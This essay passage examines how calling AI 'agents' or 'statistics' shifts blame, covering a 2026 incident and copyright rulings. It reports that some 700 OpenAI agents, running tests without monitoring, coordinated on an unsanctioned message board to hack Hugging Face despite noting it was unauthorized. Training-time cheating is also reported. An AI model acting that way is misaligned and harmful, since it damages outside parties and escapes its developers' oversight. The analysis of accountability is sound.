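About a week later, Fortune (2026) offered an excuse for the models under the heading "The AI didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". It added that the models might not have considered their actions cheating.

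In August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the independent organisations METR and Redwood Research, published a very different description in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had shared an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They wrote that the agents "realized this activity was out of scope and unethical" but joined because they thought it would be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

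The agents' written reasoning supports this better than it supports Fortune's account. One agent wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" and added that the goal was still a solution. Another called the activity "clearly infrastructure hacking" and refused to take part.

This doesn't settle whether the agents knew they were doing wrong. Like Astra's notes on its games, their written reasoning may not show what produced their actions, and a critic could say that "unauthorized" was simply a likely word to write. But this hardly affects OpenAI's responsibility, because the text was a usable warning whether or not anything understood it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company already had software that monitors such reasoning but hadn't run it on these tests. OpenAI says that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more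 than a day before the breach.

Wijk and colleagues wrote very little about OpenAI's part, because their agreement with the company didn't cover its own investigation or planned remedies. They also looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI set those limits. Their work is valuable evidence about the agents, but someone who read only that could easily conclude that the agents alone were responsible.

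OpenAI published its own findings on the same day. It wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed", and OpenAI's technical report called the models' actions "unintended" and "a byproduct" of their attempts to solve the test. This is probably true, but people at OpenAI had made many of the decisions that led up to the attack, as the company's own account shows:

- They ran the tests without the usual safeguards or monitoring.
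- They included 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Most of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group.
- An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access, in late May.
- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to one of the tests and advised that stopping it wasn't necessary.
- On 7 July, after a shutdown and some repairs, they started the tests again.

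OpenAI also found that the models had increasingly cheated in complicated ways during training, which then reinforced the cheating. It thinks this may have contributed to what happened in July.

The company admitted that the incident "should never have occurred". It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its blog post it wrote that they "should have", thereby admitting a fault.

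Journalists also divided the responsibility in different ways. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasized the company's responsibility, reporting that it "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported the company's conclusion that this was a failure of alignment as much as of security. Alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend, so both failures were OpenAI's. Fortune called the event a "rogue AI incident", which suggests an employee who betrayed a blameless employer. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) called the attack "accidental", which is fair if it means that nobody at OpenAI intended it, but an accident can still be somebody's fault.

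Matthias's argument applies to part of this. OpenAI probably couldn't have predicted that the agents would attack Hugging Face, and the agents used security flaws nobody had known about. But by the end of June its staff had seen agents getting around their restrictions, so more trouble of that kind was foreseeable. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding didn't know about the message board or realize how significant the agents' communication was. If so, there was also a gap inside the company between the people who had seen the warning signs and those who could have acted on them. Better procedures could close that gap without making the models any more predictable.

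According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would fix the cause. Under this approach, the developer would be expected to explain what its agent did.

### What each description can excuse

The word "agent" isn't the problem by itself, because it need not imply anything like a human mind. *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship*, a 2026 article, describes one view on which a system counts as an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. People can also still be responsible when they give a system a large role. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, a 2026 article on AI art, discusses treating the system as a "collaborator" but still holds the human mainly accountable, because she directs the work and decides what to keep.

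"The agent did it" becomes an excuse when the explanation stops there. In Epstein and colleagues' experiment, this kind of description helped the artist, who used the system, and hurt the technologist, who built it. OpenAI both built and used its system, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the description would help the company overall. A fairer sentence would keep the agents' part and add a decision that somebody can be asked about: "The agents broke into Hugging Face after OpenAI restarted the tests without monitoring their reasoning."

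Calling a chatbot "only a statistical tool" can also excuse the company by shifting the blame to the user. We usually hold people responsible for how they use their tools, so anyone who relies on a mere word predictor may seem to have only themselves to blame. Air Canada didn't describe its chatbot this way, but it also blamed the user when it argued that Moffatt should have checked the linked page.

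Sometimes the user deserves the blame. If the imaginary diabetes chatbot comes with a clear warning about blood disorders, a doctor who ignores it and reassures the woman with anaemia is at fault. If the company gives no warning, it bears much more of the fault, because it knew what it had tested and the woman and her doctor didn't.

Blame can also fall on whoever is nearest. Epstein and colleagues mention the idea of a "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. Their example is a passenger shouting about a cancelled flight at an airline desk employee who had nothing to do with cancelling it. A nurse who reads out a chatbot's answer because her hospital told her to use the chatbot could be blamed in the same way.

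The statistical description can also make harm look like bad luck. Matthias wrote that a machine's success rate is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question", because it doesn't guarantee that the machine will avoid an error. The rate indeed can't explain why one particular person got a wrong answer, but it is very useful for judging the decision to offer the chatbot. If the chatbot gets 5 in 1,000 questions wrong and 100,000 people ask it one similar question each, the company should expect about 500 wrong answers. Which people get them may be a matter of chance, but the company either accepted that number or didn't work it out.

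## How has the claim that models hold only statistics fared in law?

Critics aren't the only people who describe AI as statistics. AI companies do it too when somebody sues them for copying, and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Training adjusts a model's weights to fit patterns across an enormous amount of material.
2. So the weights hold statistics about that material, not copies of it.
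3. So the trained model doesn't infringe anybody's copyright.

Two courts ruled on versions of this argument in November 2025, a week apart. A German court rejected it and an English court largely accepted it.

### Nine German songs

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) set out the facts in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). Both sides accepted that the lyrics had been in the training text of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. With web search off, GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were, and it produced altered versions of the lyrics. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* reports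 that large portions were almost identical to the originals.

OpenAI replied that its models don't store any particular text. It said the weights reflect relationships among all the tokens in the training data, and that the models can only generate statistically likely sequences. It also argued that the probabilities don't exist inside the model, because they arise only when a user types something.

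GEMA answered that any randomness comes from the code that picks the tokens, not from the model. It claimed that for a memorized lyric the probability of each correct token is often close to 100%, so the same words come out almost every time.

Small differences in these probabilities compound over a whole lyric. Suppose a lyric has 300 tokens. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, its chance of producing the entire lyric by sampling is 0.9^300, or about 2 in 100 trillion. If each probability is 0.999, the chance is 74%. Both models hold "only statistics", but the second would usually reproduce the lyric in full.

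A song title is a few tokens long, so typing one supplies hardly any of the information in a 300-token lyric. If the model isn't searching the web, nearly all the rest has to come from its weights. This is a good reply to OpenAI's point that the probabilities arise only when someone uses the model. A music file makes no sound until somebody plays it, but the song is still in the file. The reply would be much weaker if GEMA's prompts had included half of each lyric.

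The Munich court decided that the models had memorized the lyrics. Under German law, a reproduction has to fix the work physically, in a form people can perceive at least indirectly. The court held that the weights met this condition even if nobody could identify which part of the model contained a given song. In a translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the court wrote that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models" and that "it can remain open how memorization works in detail".

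OpenAI also relied on an exception for text and data mining, the computer analysis of material to find patterns. The court accepted that this exception covers copies a company makes when assembling training data, but not copies that end up in the model. It also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, because the questions were too simple to have provoked them.

In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik objects that the court treated an incidental effect of training as copying and stretched the legal meaning of "reproduction" too far. He is right that developers don't want a model to recite songs, but an accidental copy can still be a copy, and the developers' intentions don't change what a user can get out of the weights. His objection is stronger as a complaint about the law, since a rule against every memorized passage could be very hard to follow. OpenAI told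 the court that nobody yet knows how to make a model unlearn a particular text.

OpenAI has appealed the ruling. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company said the ruling rested on a misunderstanding, because models learn statistical relationships and don't store copies that anyone can simply retrieve.

The same Munich court ruled against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared Suno's model to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some detail but still contain a recognizable picture or song. Ted Chiang had similarly called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web in 2023. Suno said the ruling mischaracterizes its technology, and it is considering an appeal, according to Music Week's *GEMA wins court ruling on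 breach of copyright*.

### What Getty didn't claim

The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) concerns Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written prompts. The argument about its weights is the same as for language models. Getty, a photo agency, originally complained that Stability had used its photographs in training and that the model generated pictures resembling them. It dropped the first complaint because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, and the second after Stability blocked the prompts in question.

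Getty's remaining copyright claim was that Stability had brought an "infringing copy", the model itself, into the country. Getty didn't say that the model contained any of its photographs. It argued that the model still counted as an infringing copy because developers had copied the photographs to make it, which would have been illegal in Britain.

The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted expert evidence from Professor Brox that such models "learn the statistics of patterns" and don't store their training data. One of the training datasets took up about 220 terabytes, whereas the weights fit into a 3.44-gigabyte file, about 64,000 times smaller. She found that the weights were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025), and therefore ruled that the model wasn't an infringing copy.

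Brox's arithmetic shows that the weights can't hold all the pictures, but they could hold some. The experts in the case agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to ones it was trained on. According to a technical summary that both sides had approved, a network can use most of its weights for general patterns and a few for memorizing individual examples, usually those that occur many times in the data. But the High Court of Justice had no evidence that the model had memorized any of Getty's photographs.

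The two cases ended differently mainly because GEMA claimed that the weights contained nine particular works and got the model to output most of the words, while Getty accepted that the weights contained none of its works and argued that the law didn't require them to contain any. The legal questions also differed. GEMA accused OpenAI of making copies, while Getty's surviving claim was about importing one.

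Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* calls the technical arguments about "statistical representations" decisive in the London case. The judge did rely on them, but Getty hadn't disputed them. The Freelance writes that the Suno ruling directly contradicts the London one. That seems too strong, because a court can consistently hold that a memorized song is a copy and that a model with no memorized photographs isn't one.

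The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. Tobitt (2025), in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*, quotes her view that the question has "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. The Court of Appeal is due to hear the case in November 2026. Since Getty still argues that something can be an infringing copy without containing a copy of the work, the appeal may not settle how English law would treat a model that had memorized something.

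### How much can a model memorize?

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much language models can memorize by training GPT-style networks on random data. Random data have no patterns, so a network can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. The amount memorized rose as they added data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits for each parameter, or adjustable number, in the network.

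Their largest network had 1.5 billion parameters, so its capacity was about:

1,500,000,000 × 3.6 bits = 5.4 billion bits = 675 megabytes

A training text as long as Olmo 3's, with 5.9 trillion tokens of about four characters each, would be roughly 35,000 times too big for the model to store. But nine song lyrics of 2,000 characters each would take up only about 0.003% of its capacity, even without compression. So the capacity limit supports the claim that a model can't have copied everything, but it is almost no evidence about whether the model has copied a particular song.

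Morris and colleagues trained networks on increasingly large datasets. The networks memorized until they reached capacity, then began to generalize and memorized individual examples less, as we would expect if training rewards compression. A lyric that appears on hundreds of websites is an exception, because predicting it word for word lowers the loss on every copy. The Munich judgment cites this kind of repetition as one reason a model may reproduce a text.

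The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter doesn't apply to every model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar test, in which another family of transformers learned random labels, and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. It cautions that this is the most its networks stored, not an upper limit for the design. Morris and colleagues' networks were also far smaller than most current chatbots, and you can't tell from a model's total capacity which texts it has stored.

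Even the simplest statistics can contain copies, as the four-word counts from Shakespeare do. If a sequence of words has only one continuation in the table, the "statistic" is the next word of the play. So even when everyone agrees that a system holds statistics, it does not follow that the system holds no copies.

### How the EU defined an AI system

European lawmakers needed a definition of AI that would cover chatbots but not every spreadsheet. Under the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act, software counted as an AI system if it produced outputs such as predictions or decisions for goals set by people, and if its developers had used at least one technique from a list. The list included machine learning, logic-based methods and "statistical approaches".

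Read literally, the definition would have counted a shop's spreadsheet as an AI system if it averaged last month's milk sales to predict tomorrow's, because an average is a statistical approach and the result is a prediction. Most of the proposed duties applied only to risky uses, so the shop would have faced few of them. But the definition would still have covered a great deal of ordinary software that people don't usually think of as AI.

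The Act the EU adopted in 2024 has no such list. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system, with some degree of autonomy, that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. One of the Act's introductory paragraphs excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so Weizenbaum's ELIZA would probably not qualify. A language model does qualify, because it learned from data which words to produce.

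The word "infers" doesn't exclude simple statistics either, because statistics also involves inference. Jun Liu's guess about the balls in the jar is an inference, and so is an estimate of tomorrow's milk sales. The Commission tried to address this in guidelines published in February 2025. It accepts that some systems can infer in a narrow way, but excludes them because they have little capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their own output.

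One excluded group is "simple prediction systems", whose performance a basic statistical rule can match. The guidelines give the examples of a program that always predicts a share's average past price and one that uses the average time for earlier customer-support requests to estimate how long a new one will take.

A program that averages share prices and GPT-4 are both applied statistics, but the definition covers only GPT-4, so the label "statistics" can't be used to tell them apart. They differ in how much is learned from the data. In the share-price program, a person chose the whole method and the data supply one number. In a language model, people choose the type of network and how to train it, and training sets billions of numbers that determine what the network does with a sentence.

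The cases in between are less clear. In a passage about mathematical optimization, the guidelines mention linear and logistic regression among established methods that don't go beyond basic data processing. Logistic regression adds up weighted facts about a case and turns the total into a probability, and banks have long used it to decide who gets a loan. The Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use of AI, so a bank would want to know whether its formula counts as AI. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final answer.

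### What each description achieved

The statistical description helped Stability, but it was not really tested in that case because Getty never claimed that a particular photograph was in the weights. It did little for OpenAI, because the Munich court could accept that the models work by probability and still find the lyrics in them. GEMA's claim of "memorization" succeeded because it concerned nine named songs and the judges could check it. The Commission's phrase "statistical approaches" would have given regulators a very wide reach, but lawmakers dropped it because it covered too much.

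OpenAI and Chiang both describe language models in terms of statistics, but OpenAI does it to deny that they copy and Chiang to deny that they understand. These denials are in tension, because the less a model copies, the more its success has to come from general patterns, which people who credit models with understanding cite as evidence. The idea of a stochastic parrot stitching together its training text would have been more useful to GEMA than to OpenAI. A model could neither copy nor understand if it had learned only general patterns in how people use words, but a company that makes this defence is still claiming that its model has learned a lot.

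Both judgments also use the word "understand", which Chiang objects to. In its account of the facts, the Munich court wrote that language models "understand and generate" natural language. The technical summary in the High Court of Justice's judgment says that a network has to "recognise and understand the general patterns" in its training data. Neither decision depended on whether these descriptions were true.
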